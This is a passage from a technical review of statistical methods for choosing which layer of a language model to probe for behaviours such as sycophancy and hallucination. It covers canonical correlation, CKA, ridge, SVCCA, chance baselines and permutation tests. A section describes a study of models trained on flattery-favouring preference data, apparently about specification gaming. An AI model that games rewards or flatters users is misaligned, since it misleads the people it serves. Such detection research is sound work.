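*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) came close to a layer search of this kind. It studied how Llama-3-8B infers a task from examples in its prompt, using 34 relations such as country to capital. At layer 30, the researchers computed the cross-covariance between activations and a matrix of targets. They needed 68 to 73 of the 4,096 directions to cover 98% of the sum of squared singular values. One-hot labels for 34 relations would allow at most 33 directions,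 so the targets must have contained more than the identity of the relation.

Tang and colleagues chose layer 30 before using the singular values, by copying activations from intact prompts into corrupted ones, layer by layer, to see where the model's accuracy recovered. They call the pattern of singular values "purely correlational" and use it only to choose directions within the layer.

The number of directions also depends on the rule for counting them. Tang et al. and Qiu et al. sum the squared singular values, Li et al. sum the unsquared values, and SAL stops when the next value is small enough relative to the first. In the three-class example, the first direction accounts for 75% of the sum of squares but only 63% of the plain sum. A 70% threshold would therefore keep one direction if the values are squared and two if they are not. Keeping only one would lose the contrast between genuine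 and sycophantic agreement.

### Differences in scale between layers

Singular values grow in proportion to the activations, and activations usually get longer with depth. Kumar and colleagues measured the average activation length at five layers of each model. From the first of these layers to the last, it grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. At matching depths, the activations of GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times as long as Llama's. *Angular Steering* (2025) found exponential growth with depth in every model it tested, though the pattern differed even between models in the same family.

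The growth occurs because the residual stream is a running sum, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains. If the layers' additions were independent and equally large, the stream's length would grow with the square root of their number, or by a factor of about 2.6 between layers 4 and 28. Llama's factor of 8.8 over those layers suggests that later additions are larger or point in similar directions. The Beam model divides its stream by this square root to keep the scale steady, so the usual upward trend does not occur in every model.

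Longer activations do not necessarily give the network more usable information. In most current transformers, each block normalises the residual stream before using it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that the computation therefore depends far more on the activation's direction than on its length. If the class averages in Llama stayed the same distance apart relative to the length of the activations, the raw singular value would still rise almost ninefold between layers 4 and 28, and the researcher would find a late peak caused only by the growth in activation length.

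There are several simple corrections:

| Correction | What it achieves | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the singular value by the layer's average activation length | Puts layers on a common scale and leaves the directions alone | A large offset shared by all examples lowers the score |
| Divide it by the square root of the layer's total variance | Compares the gap between classes with the spread of the data | Counts all spread equally, even at right angles to the gap |
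| Scale every activation to length 1 before computing *C* | Also removes differences in length between examples | Loses anything the length says about the label |
| Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing *C* | Stops a few large coordinates from dominating | Magnifies noise in coordinates that hardly vary |

The first and third corrections should usually give similar profiles, because activations within a layer have similar lengths. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured the standard deviation of the lengths as a fraction of their average. After the first three layers, this fraction was at most 0.085 in the four main models and at most 0.146 across all eight. Kumar and colleagues repeated their whole analysis with activations scaled to length 1, so that no result would depend on scale.

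The fourth correction can change the profile more. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that an activation's length is unevenly distributed over its coordinates, so a few coordinates can dominate the raw matrix. In the picture of red and blue dots, the horizontal coordinate starts with twice the weight of the vertical one. After dividing by the standard deviations, the vertical coordinate has about seven times the weight of the horizontal one. Dividing works well in this example because the two coordinates are almost uncorrelated. Real activations have thousands of correlated coordinates, and only whitening accounts for those correlations.

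It helps to plot the raw profile beside one with either of the first two corrections. Both corrections only divide each layer's score by a number and leave the left singular vectors unchanged, so a peak that disappears after correction was due to scale.

### Signals that averages miss

Correcting for scale doesn't help if the class averages are equal. Suppose a layer has one coordinate for whether the reply agrees with the user and another for whether the user is right, and all four combinations are equally common. The reply is correct exactly when the two coordinates match. Correct and incorrect replies have the same average activation, halfway along both coordinates, so the layer's cross-covariance with correctness is zero, even though a nonlinear classifier could read correctness from the layer perfectly. The H-SAL paper mentions this kind of dependence, known as exclusive or, as a case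 that covariance can miss.

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) examined how much this matters for hallucination, in which a model states something false or unsupported. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters factual and hallucinated answers from three datasets and recorded the activation at the last token. Scoring answers only by their position along the mean difference gave an average AUROC of 0.834, where chance is 0.5. Logistic regression on all coordinates, without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), reached 0.928. The mean difference alone therefore achieved 78% of that classifier's gain over chance, and 74% of the gain of their best simple probe, a regularised logistic regression with an AUROC of 0.952.

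They also report that the AUROC falls to 0.499 when they remove the mean difference, and treat this as evidence that the signal is a mean shift. This result is less informative than it looks, because *LEACE* proves that removing the mean difference reduces any linear classifier to chance on the same data, whatever the structure of the signal. A better test is whether a nonlinear classifier outperforms a linear one on the original activations. Lee and colleagues tried a small neural network, and its AUROC stayed within 0.002 of that of regularised logistic regression in all nine combinations of model and dataset. A score based only on averages therefore seems to miss little of the signal, at least in these data.

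The gap between 0.834 and 0.952 comes mostly from how a classifier weights the coordinates. Linear discriminant analysis with a stabilised covariance estimate reached 0.920, closing 73% of the gap. Unlike the raw singular value, it adjusts the mean difference for the within-class covariance.

Finding the signal still requires labels, because the mean difference accounts for less than 3% of the total variance. On TruthfulQA, a probe had an AUROC of 0.795 when limited to the five directions of greatest variance, and 0.926 when given five directions chosen for their covariance with the labels.

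The study's results are less encouraging for choosing layers. Lee and colleagues ranked layers by Cohen's *d*, the gap between the class averages divided by the spread along the mean difference, and averaged the predictions of probes on the top five. This gave an AUROC of 0.943, barely above the 0.941 from using the middle layer alone. Ranking layers by the probes' cross-validated performance gave 0.954. The differences are small because many neighbouring layers carried the signal, but they suggest that the distance between averages is a rough guide to which layer works best for a probe, even after allowing for spread in that one direction.

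The mean difference also varied with the data. Directions from different datasets had an average cosine similarity of about 0.12, compared with 0.85 for two halves of TruthfulQA that covered different categories of question. Pooling several datasets under one label can therefore weaken the score. If three equally large datasets had mean differences of the same length at right angles to each other, the pooled mean difference would be 58% as long as each of them. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction from the prepared answers did not work on the model's own answers (AUROC 0.477), and the mean difference for the model's own answers was almost at right angles to that direction.

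## Correcting for variance with canonical correlation

Activations spread more in some directions than in others, and dividing a layer's singular value by one number doesn't correct for this. Canonical correlation measures the gap between class averages relative to the spread in each direction, and also accounts for correlations between coordinates.

### The whitened cross-covariance

Let *T* be the covariance matrix of a layer's activations over all the examples, and *L* the covariance matrix of the labels. Multiplying the centred activations by *T*^(−1/2), the inverse square root of *T*, whitens them, and *L*^(−1/2) does the same for the labels. The cross-covariance of the whitened data is

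*K* = *T*^(−1/2) *C* *L*^(−1/2)

The canonical correlations are the singular values of *K*. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, derive this from the correlation between a mix of activations with weights *w* and a mix of labels with weights *s*:

ρ = *w*ᵀ*Cs* / (√(*w*ᵀ*Tw*) √(*s*ᵀ*Ls*))

Setting *w* = *T*^(−1/2)*u* and *s* = *L*^(−1/2)*v* turns the right-hand side into *u*ᵀ*Kv* divided by the lengths of *u* and *v*. Its largest possible value is the first singular value of *K*. Each later singular value is the highest correlation among mixes uncorrelated with the earlier ones. To read the label from the original activations, the researcher needs the weights *T*^(−1/2)*u* rather than *u*.

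With one-hot labels, *L* has no inverse because the label columns always add up to 1. Dropping any one column fixes this without changing the canonical correlations.

### The formula for two classes

With a 0/1 label there is only one canonical correlation, *r*. Write *m* for the mean difference and *q* for *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of examples that show the behaviour. The variance of the label is also *q*, and the cross-covariance is *C* = *qm*, so

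*r*² = *C*ᵀ*T*⁻¹*C* / *q* = *q* *m*ᵀ*T*⁻¹*m*

The total covariance is the within-class covariance *W* plus a term for the gap between the averages:

*T* = *W* + *q* *mm*ᵀ

Let *D*² = *m*ᵀ*W*⁻¹*m*. Multiplying both sides of the last equation by *W*⁻¹*m* gives *TW*⁻¹*m* = (1 + *qD*²)*m*, and therefore *T*⁻¹*m* = *W*⁻¹*m* / (1 + *qD*²). Substituting this into the formula for *r*² gives

*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*)*D*² / (1 + *p*(1 − *p*)*D*²)

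*D* is the distance between the class means measured in within-class standard deviations, also called the Mahalanobis distance. If the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class, *D*² is the sum, over coordinates, of the squared gap between the class means divided by the within-class variance. For the red and blue dots, that is (2/10)² + (1/0.5)² = 4.04, which gives the canonical correlation of 0.71 quoted earlier.

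An ordinary linear regression that predicts the label from the activations gives the same number. Its least-squares weights are *b* = *T*⁻¹*C*, and the variance of its predictions is *b*ᵀ*Tb* = *C*ᵀ*T*⁻¹*C*. Dividing this by the variance of the label gives the regression's *R*², the fraction of the label's variance that it explains, which equals *r*². A researcher can therefore get the canonical correlation from any regression routine.

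The regression weights are proportional to *W*⁻¹*m*, the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant. This direction has the largest gap between the class averages relative to the spread within the classes. For the red and blue dots, the vertical coordinate has 200 times the weight of the horizontal one in this direction, but only half the horizontal one's weight in the mean difference.

Class balance still affects *r*. A layer with *D* = 2 has a canonical correlation of 0.71 if half the examples show the behaviour, and 0.51 if a tenth do. This does not change the order of the layers within one dataset, but *D* is better for comparing datasets.

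Canonical correlation can also distinguish between layers where probe accuracy has levelled off near 100%. If the classes are equally common and normally distributed with equal variance, a probe can reach 97.7% accuracy at *D* = 4 and 99.9% at *D* = 6. The canonical correlations are 0.89 and 0.95.

### Two layers that change places

Suppose two layers have two coordinates each, and the two classes are equally common. Layer A has a mean difference of (1, 0) between the classes and within-class variances of 0.25 and 1. Layer B has a mean difference of (4, 0), and both its within-class variances are 16. The coordinates are uncorrelated within each class.

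The raw singular value is a quarter of the length of the mean difference, so it is 0.25 for layer A and four times as large, 1.0, for layer B. The canonical correlation is higher for layer A because it accounts for variance. Layer A has *D*² = 1²/0.25 = 4 and layer B has *D*² = 4²/16 = 1, so their canonical correlations are √(1/2) ≈ 0.71 and √(0.25/1.25) ≈ 0.45. If the activations with and without the behaviour are each normally distributed, the best linear rule would be right 84% of the time at layer A and 69% at layer B.

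Dividing the singular value by the square root of the layer's total variance also puts layer A first, though only by 0.20 to 0.17. That lead depends on the variance of layer A's second coordinate, which is unrelated to the label. If that variance were 4 instead of 1, layer A's score would fall to 0.12 and layer B would come first again, but the canonical correlations would not change.

### More than two classes

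Whitening can also change the order of the contrasts within a layer. In the earlier three-class example, the horizontal contrast between disagreement and agreement had a singular value of 0.82, and the vertical contrast between genuine and sycophantic agreement had one of 0.47. The class averages have a variance of 2 horizontally and 0.67 vertically.

Suppose the within-class variance is 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically. Each squared canonical correlation is then the share of a coordinate's total variance that comes from differences between the class averages. This share is 2/(2 + 4) ≈ 0.33 for the horizontal coordinate and 0.67/(0.67 + 0.25) ≈ 0.73 for the vertical one. The correlations are therefore 0.58 and 0.85, so the contrast between genuine and sycophantic agreement is now the stronger one.

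To plot a profile, the researcher has to combine several correlations into one score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, lists the mean and the mean square as the usual choices, along with the sum of squares, known as Pillai's trace. The mean square and the sum of squares rank layers identically when the labels stay the same. All these summaries combine different contrasts, so a layer that represents only agreement can still get a fairly high score. A researcher interested only in sycophancy can drop the disagreements and compute a single canonical correlation for the contrast between the two kinds of agreement.

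### Scores along the mean difference

Cohen's *d*, the score by which Lee and colleagues ranked layers, is also known as d-prime, or *d*′. For any direction *w*,

*d*′² = (*w*ᵀ*m*)² / (*w*ᵀ*Ww*)

The correlation between the label and an activation's position along *w* follows the same formula as before, with *d*′ in place of *D*:

*r*(*w*)² = *p*(1 − *p*)*d*′² / (1 + *p*(1 − *p*)*d*′²)

The right-hand side always rises with *d*′, so ranking layers by *d*′ is the same as ranking them by label correlation along one chosen direction. Other separability scores along that direction are also functions of *r*(*w*). The ratio of between-class variance to total variance is *r*(*w*)², and the ratio of between-class to within-class variance is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*′². The discriminability term in LayerNavigator, a method for choosing steering layers, is another score of this kind. The equivalence with *r*(*w*)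 is exact only if the score weights each class's variance by that class's frequency.

Canonical correlation uses the direction that correlates most strongly with the label, so it is never lower than the correlation along the mean difference. The two are equal when the within-class spread is the same in every direction. They are also equal in layers A and B, where the mean difference lies along a single uncorrelated coordinate. They differ widely for the red and blue dots, because the mean difference points mostly along the noisy horizontal coordinate. Along that coordinate, *d*′ is 0.25 and the label correlation is 0.12, much lower than the canonical correlation of 0.71.

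Correlated noise has a similar effect. Suppose the class averages differ by 1 in the first coordinate and are equal in the second. Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Along the mean difference, *d*′ is 1 and the label correlation is 0.45. But the two coordinates share most of their noise, so subtracting 0.9 times the second from the first cancels much of it. *D* is 2.3, and the canonical correlation is 0.75.

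In Lee and colleagues' hallucination data from language models, the AUROC was 0.834 along the mean difference and 0.920 for linear discriminant analysis. If the projected activations were normally distributed with equal variance in both classes, these AUROCs would correspond to label correlations of about 0.57 and 0.70 in balanced data. That gap is large enough that correcting for variance could change the order of the layers if the gap varies with depth.

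### Whether variance should count

Multiplying the activations by any invertible matrix leaves the canonical correlations unchanged. Morcos and colleagues consider this a strength because the next layer typically starts with a linear transformation, whose weights can undo any stretching.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues instead that the variance along a direction carries information that canonical correlation discards, because networks trained from different random starting points develop similar high-variance directions and gradient descent learns first along such directions. The paper also proves that any score unchanged by invertible linear transformations, as canonical correlation is, gives the same result for every layer that has at least as many coordinates as there are examples. With 1,000 replies and 3,584 coordinates,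 a linear rule can generally fit any labels perfectly, so the canonical correlation would be 1 at every layer.

Their alternative is centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear form, applied to activations and labels, it is the sum of the squared singular values of *C*, divided by the product of the sizes of *T* and *L*. The size of a matrix here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. CKA needs no matrix inverse and works with few examples. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) chose it for this reason in *Layer by Layer*, where they compared a version of Llama 2 7B trained on more than 60 tasks with versions trained on one task each. Some of their datasets had fewer examples than the model's 4,096 coordinates per layer.

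CKA is 0.22 for layer A and 0.16 for layer B. Raising the variance of layer A's irrelevant coordinate from 1 to 4 lowers that layer's CKA to 0.06. CKA therefore measures how much of the layer's overall variation lines up with the label, while canonical correlation measures how well a linear rule can read the label. Canonical correlation is the right measure for the reading claim, because a probe can rescale any direction. The argument about few examples is a practical one that regularisation can largely address.

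### Ridge, SVCCA and projection weighting

Ridge regularisation adds a constant λ to every diagonal entry of *T* before inverting it. Directions with little variance then get less weight, which stabilises the estimate. As λ grows, *T* has less influence, and the leading direction for a 0/1 label turns from Fisher's discriminant towards the mean difference. Ridge scores are therefore a compromise between canonical correlation and the raw singular value.

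Using the same λ for every layer makes the score depend on each layer's scale again. With λ = 1, the regularised score is 0.41 for layer A and 0.44 for layer B, so the wrong layer still ranks first. Setting λ to a fixed fraction of each layer's average variance avoids this, as does tuning λ separately for each layer on held-out data.

In *SVCCA* (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) reduce the number of dimensions in the activations before computing canonical correlations. They apply singular value decomposition to the activations alone, keep enough of the leading directions to explain 99% of the variance, and discard the rest as mostly noise. In one image classifier, 25 directions chosen by this method gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 neurons of a layer.

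The weakness of this approach for behaviour labels is that the first step ignores the labels. In layer A, the direction with the most variance is the irrelevant second coordinate, so keeping only one direction would reduce the score to zero:

| Score | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw singular value | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Canonical correlation | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 in both layers | 0.41 | 0.44 |
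| Ridge, λ = 10% of the layer's average variance | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| SVCCA keeping one direction | 0.00 | 0.45 |

A 99% threshold is much less drastic but still risky, because the mean difference accounted for less than 3% of the variance in Lee and colleagues' data. *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (2020) used both methods to match neurons between networks and found that the results depended on the number of directions kept in SVCCA but not on λ in the ridge version. Ridge is therefore the better default for a layer search. SVCCA suits comparisons between two sets of activations that are both large and noisy. For example, *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and found the closest match between middle layers.

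Morcos and colleagues introduced projection weighting, which averages the correlations after weighting each one according to how much of the layer's activations its direction accounts for. With a single 0/1 label there is only one correlation, so the weighting has no effect. In the three-class example, the noisy horizontal direction gets 72% of the weight, and the average falls from 0.72 to 0.65.

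Kornblith and colleagues show that projection weighting is closely related to a regression that predicts the activations from the labels. A weighted score therefore partly measures how much of the layer's variance the labels explain. The weighting is useful when there are hundreds of label columns, many of which may pick up only noise, but it can hide a behaviour that accounts for little of the layer's variance.

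Another variant, sparse canonical correlation, lets only a few coordinates have nonzero weights. Wu, Rousseau and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity*, used it to relate a text model's final embeddings to the words in newsgroup posts, and recovered directions for topics such as computers and religion. Sparsity makes the weights easier to interpret, but the method assumes that few coordinates carry the signal. Raghu and colleagues' experiments are evidence against that assumption for hidden layers. In their image classifier, 100 selected neurons could not match the accuracy of 20 SVCCA directions, which suggests that each direction was spread over several neurons.

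### Layer profiles of speech models

Raghu and colleagues also produced an early version of a layer profile by measuring how strongly each layer of an image classifier correlated with the network's final score for each of five classes. The correlation for fire engines rose earlier in the network than the correlations for four dog breeds, and breeds that look alike had similar curves. However, the scores were the network's own outputs rather than independent labels, so layers near the output were bound to correlate strongly with them.

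The best-documented work with external labels comes from speech research. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-Wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, studied wav2vec 2.0, a model that learns from unlabelled recordings by identifying hidden stretches of sound. They correlated its layers with word embeddings, which are vectors that represent word meanings. In the version with 24 transformer layers, the correlation was highest at layers 14 to 16. Layer 15 did best on a separate test of whether the model's vectors reflected human judgements of word similarity. For speech sounds and word identity, they used mutual information, a different measure of dependence.

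In their later comparison of 11 models, Pasad and colleagues used canonical correlation for these labels too. They took about 7,000 segments of speech for each type of label, covering 39 speech sounds (phones) and 500 words, and turned the labels into one-hot vectors. They fitted the projections on 80% of the data, tuned the ridge constants on another 10% and computed the correlations on the remaining 10%. Each layer's score is the average projection-weighted correlation over nine such runs.

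Models trained to recover features close to the raw sound, such as wav2vec 2.0, had the most phone and word information in intermediate layers and somewhat less near the top. Models trained to predict categories derived from an intermediate layer, such as HuBERT, had more of it in the higher layers. The layers of a randomly initialised model differed little from one another, so the architecture alone did not produce these peaks.

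In wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, both phone and word scores tracked how well a predictor trained on a single layer recognised phones and transcribed speech. For tasks that depend on meaning, such as classifying a speaker's intent, word scores tracked performance more closely than phone scores did. The rank correlation between word scores and performance averaged 0.90. An alternative method, which trains a predictor on all layers at once and uses the weight it gives each layer, averaged 0.66.

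The scores were better at narrowing the choice of layers than at finding the single best one. For tasks about meaning, the best layer was always among the top three by word score. For phone recognition and transcription, it was among the top six by both scores, which barely narrows the choice in a model with 12 transformer layers. A high score also did not guarantee success. The predictor failed to train for speech recognition on layers 22 and 24 of the large wav2vec 2.0 model, although their phone score was a decent 0.6.

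Clark, Cevoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Speech Self-Supervised Learning at Multiple Resolutions*, compared the word profiles of models trained in different ways. Multi-Resolution HuBERT processes speech at two time scales and has an additional training objective partway through the network. Its profile peaks near the middle and again near the end. The middle peak disappeared in a version without the additional objective, but remained in a version with only one time scale. Transcription was also worse without the objective, with a word error rate of 6.35% compared with about 5.8% with it. A known change in training therefore changed the profile, which is stronger evidence of the profile's validity than a correlation across the layers of one model.

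### A perfect probe and a small gap

*Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming*, an anonymous conference submission, describes a language model for which raw and whitened scores would lead to very different choices of layer. The researchers trained three versions of a Qwen-3 model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The aligned version used ordinary preference data, the second used pairs that favoured long replies, and the third used pairs that favoured flattery. They recorded the MLP output of each of the 36 layers, averaged over tokens.

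At layer 6, linear probes could tell whether the flattering or the aligned version had produced an activation with 99.9% to 100% accuracy, compared with about 67% for always guessing the larger class. Accuracy fell almost to that baseline by layer 8 and rose again in the later layers. By contrast, the separation between the two versions' average activations was close to zero at layer 6 and grew to about 19 at layer 35, where the probes were good but not perfect.

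The formula for *r* shows how this can happen. At layer 6, a gap of 0.1 with a within-class standard deviation of 0.01 would give a canonical correlation of 0.98. At layer 35, a gap of 19 with a standard deviation of 10 would give 0.69. Choosing the layer by canonical correlation instead of raw singular value would therefore change the choice from layer 35 to layer 6.

But the near-zero separation that the paper reports at layer 6 is hard to reconcile with a second analysis in the paper, where the aligned version's average activation at that layer is 14.3 and 21.1 units away from those of the other two versions. The contrast between the two layers may therefore come partly from how the paper measured separation.

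The labels are a bigger problem, because they record which version of the model produced each activation rather than how sycophantic the reply was. Training changed the weights of each version, and even a constant shift in a layer's output would let a probe identify the version perfectly. On the paper's automatic measure of sycophancy, the three versions scored 0.408, 0.409 and 0.407, with no significant differences. A regression from the activations to the sycophancy score explained none of its variance at any layer. So neither layer 6 nor layer 35 can count as the place where this model encodes sycophancy.

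### Closest methods for choosing layers

No published paper appears to use the cross-covariance with behaviour labels, its singular value decomposition and canonical correlation together to choose a layer of a language model. The nearest method is in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, where Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025) make a model faster by replacing some of its attention layers with linear maps. To choose the layers, they compute the canonical correlations ρ between each attention layer's input and output. When these are close to 1, a linear map can predict the output well. They prove that the relative error of the replacement is at most the sum of 1 − ρ² over the canonical correlations, and rank the layers by this bound.

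Replacing 12 attention layers of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in this way made it 32% faster and reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. The ranking uses no behaviour labels, but the experiment shows that whitening full-width activations is computationally practical. Processing all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B took about 14 minutes.

Two steering methods share other parts of the procedure. *Metacognitive Steering* (2026) takes the activation differences within contrast pairs at four layers, joins them into one matrix and applies singular value decomposition to find variation that the layers share. It decomposes these differences without using outcome labels, so a leading direction could be something like answer polarity. Cho and colleagues use outcome labels but correlate each sparse-autoencoder feature with them separately, whereas canonical correlation would also account for noise that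 features share. They then test the selected features by steering and discard those that do not improve performance. Bajwa and Poesio use separate measures to choose their detection layer and their block of steering layers.

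## Checking that a peak is not sampling noise

Every layer profile has a highest point, even if the labels are random. With thousands of activation coordinates and a few hundred examples, random labels can also produce fairly high scores. A researcher therefore needs to know how high the scores would be if no layer held any information about the behaviour, and how likely the peak would be to move with a different sample of examples.

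### How high random labels score

Without regularisation, canonical correlation fits any labels perfectly once there are as many coordinates as examples. In *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile*, Wang, McPherson and colleagues (2026) saw this overfitting when they related brain scans to cognitive test scores. With samples of 50 people, the correlation averaged 1.00 on the people used for fitting and −0.03 on other people.

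Reducing the activations to fewer components lowers the chance score but does not bring it to zero. Suppose a researcher has 400 examples and keeps the 50 directions of greatest variance. After centring, the 400 labels can vary in 399 independent ways, and a regression on 50 components can match 50 of them. Random labels therefore have an expected *R*² of 50/399, or about 0.125, which corresponds to a canonical correlation of about 0.35. If a model had 32 layers with independent results, the best would score about 0.42 on average. Real signals also look stronger than they are, so a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as roughly 0.45. These figures assume that the researcher chose the components without using the labels. Choosing those that correlate best with the labels would raise the chance score further.

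The raw singular value has the same problem. Suppose a layer has 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and there are 200 examples in each class. Even if the behaviour has no effect on the activations, the difference between the two class averages will have a variance of 1/200 + 1/200 = 0.01 in each coordinate. The squared differences add up to about 41, so chance alone gives a mean difference of length about 6.4. A true shift of 0.05 in every coordinate has a length of only 0.05 × √4,096 = 3.2.

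With that true shift, the best linear rule would classify 95% of examples correctly if the activations are normally distributed. But the shift only lengthens the measured mean difference from 6.4 to about 7.2, because the true and chance parts are nearly at right angles. The measured direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with the true one, and a classifier that uses it would get about 76% of new examples right.

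The expected squared length of the chance part is the layer's total within-class variance multiplied by (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀), where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the class sizes. A layer with four times the variance therefore gets a chance score twice as high. Activations usually grow with depth, so random labels would tend to produce scores that rise with depth too. Dividing each score by the square root of the layer's total variance makes the chance scores roughly equal across layers, though still above zero.

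*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves more generally that if two unrelated sets of data have *d* and *k* uncorrelated coordinates of unit variance, the squared singular values of their cross-covariance add up to *dk*/(*n* − 1) on average. With 50 whitened components and one label, this is the 50/399 above. Replacing the label with a vector of ten uncorrelated entries makes the total expected by chance ten times as large.

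Gröger and colleagues also show that chance scores can distort real comparisons. Earlier work had found that language models and vision models represent the same content more similarly as the models improve. In their replication with linear CKA, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when they corrected for model width and for picking the best-matching pair of layers.

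### Singular values of pure noise

Random matrix theory describes the singular values of large tables of random numbers. Swain, Ridout and Nemenman (2025), in *Distribution of singular values in large sample cross-covariance matrices*, use it to work out what the cross-covariance of two unrelated datasets looks like. The nonzero singular values fill a band whose edges depend on the number of examples and the two numbers of coordinates. If there are far more activation coordinates (*d*) than examples (*n*), and fewer label coordinates (*k*) than examples, the edges of the band are approximately

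√(*d*/*n*) × (1 ± √(*k*/*n*))

This assumes that every coordinate has a variance of 1. With 4,096 activation coordinates, 400 examples and a single label, noise gives a singular value of about 3.2. That agrees with the mean difference of 6.4, because the singular value is half the mean difference when a balanced label has unit variance. With 100 label coordinates, noise gives 100 singular values spread from about 1.6 to 4.8. A researcher might mistake this gradual decline for a behaviour that the layer encodes in many directions, but only values above about 4.8 would be evidence of a relation.

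The formula applies to independent, normally distributed coordinates, but real activations are neither independent nor equally variable. In the example with 4,096 independent coordinates, the chance length of 6.4 varies by about 1% from sample to sample. If the same total variance lay in 10 directions, the length would vary by more than 20%. The formula therefore gives a rough estimate of the sampling noise, but a threshold for a real layer has to come from that layer's own activations.

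In *Better Together* (2025), Swain and colleagues added a shared signal to the noise. They found that the signal cannot be detected below a certain strength, and that it always became detectable in the cross-covariance at a lower strength than in either dataset's own covariance. A researcher who picks out the prominent directions in the activations before comparing them with the labels may therefore miss a signal that the cross-covariance would have shown.

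### How many examples are enough

The best guidance on sample size comes from neuroscience, where researchers use canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and partial least squares (PLS) to relate brain measurements to behaviour. PLS in this field is usually the singular value decomposition of the unwhitened cross-covariance, so findings about PLS are directly relevant to the raw score.

Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, simulated datasets with known correlations. When the true correlation was 0.3, CCA needed about 50 examples per feature to detect it 90% of the time and keep the errors in its strength and weights within 10%. Features on both sides count, so 50 activation components and one label would require about 2,550 examples. Typical brain studies had about five examples per feature. Across 100 published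 analyses, the number of examples per feature alone explained 83% of the variation in the reported correlations, which suggests that many of those correlations reflected the sample size more than the brain. A review, *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders*, found that most studies fitted and tested their models on the same people, and that most had fewer than 10 participants per feature, the loosest guideline.

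A layer search can often use fewer examples, because the required number falls steeply as the true correlation rises. Lee and colleagues' hallucination data, for instance, imply label correlations of about 0.57 to 0.70. A few hundred examples may be enough to detect a relation but too few to measure its strength. Wang and colleagues found that about 500 people were enough for replicable results with their brain and cognitive measures. But at that size, the correlation on new people was 0.15 for healthy participants and 0.24 for those with a history of psychoactive substance use, compared with 0.27 and 0.33 in the largest samples.

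A statistically significant result may not be stable. *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships* reports a relation between cortical thickness and behavioural problems that was significant at *p* < 0.001 in data from more than 9,000 children, but was not consistently stable or reproducible.

Directions found from the raw cross-covariance can be stable across samples but wrong. Helmer and colleagues found that, with few examples, PLS weights, which come from this matrix, were biased towards the direction of greatest variance in the data. Weights from separate samples therefore agreed with one another more than with the true weights. CCA weights did not show this bias.

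### Scoring on held-out examples

Cross-validation removes most of the chance score. The researcher divides the examples into, for example, five folds, keeping related examples in the same fold. The researcher uses four folds to compute the averages, components and weights and to choose the ridge constant, then applies the weights to the fifth fold and correlates the results with the labels. This is repeated until each fold has been the test set, and the layer's score is the average over folds. Random labels now score about zero instead of 0.35, because chance correlations in four folds are unlikely to recur in the fifth.

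Li, Hasegawa-Johnson and McElwain (2024) scored the layers of speech models this way in *Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models on Children's Speech and Infant Vocalizations*. They split about 30,000 speech sounds, 600 of each type, into ten folds and averaged the canonical correlation over three of the test folds.

Cross-validated scores underestimate the true correlation because the weights come from a limited sample and so are not the best ones. Helmer and colleagues found that this underestimate was about as large as the overestimate without cross-validation. Reporting both scores gives a rough range for the true correlation. A wide gap between them means the researcher needs more examples or fewer components.

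A simpler way to correct the raw score is to split the examples into two random halves, compute the mean difference in each, and take the dot product of the two vectors. The sampling noise in the two halves is independent and contributes zero on average, so the expected value is the squared length of the true mean difference. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, the squared length measured on all the data averages 51, of which 41 is noise. The split-half product averages 10.2, the square of the true length of 3.2, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Averaging the product over many random splits makes it steadier.

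The sign of the product matters because noise can align the two halves along the same axis by chance, since it is largest along the directions of greatest variance. The halves are then as likely to point in opposite directions as in the same one, so the signed product averages zero. Absolute cosine similarity would average above zero and could make noise look like a stable direction.

The highest of 32 noisy layer scores is usually high partly by chance, even when the scores come from held-out examples. The researcher should therefore measure the top-scoring layer again on examples that played no part in choosing it.

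### Shuffling the labels across the whole search

A permutation test shows how high the best layer would score if the labels had nothing to do with the activations. Gröger and colleagues use this kind of test for the best match between two models' layers, and it carries over directly to a layer search:

1. Score every layer with the real labels and record the highest score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, and use the same shuffled labels at every layer.
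3. Repeat the entire search, including any tuning, and record the highest score again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.
5. Count the shuffles whose highest score equals or exceeds the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. This is the *p*-value.

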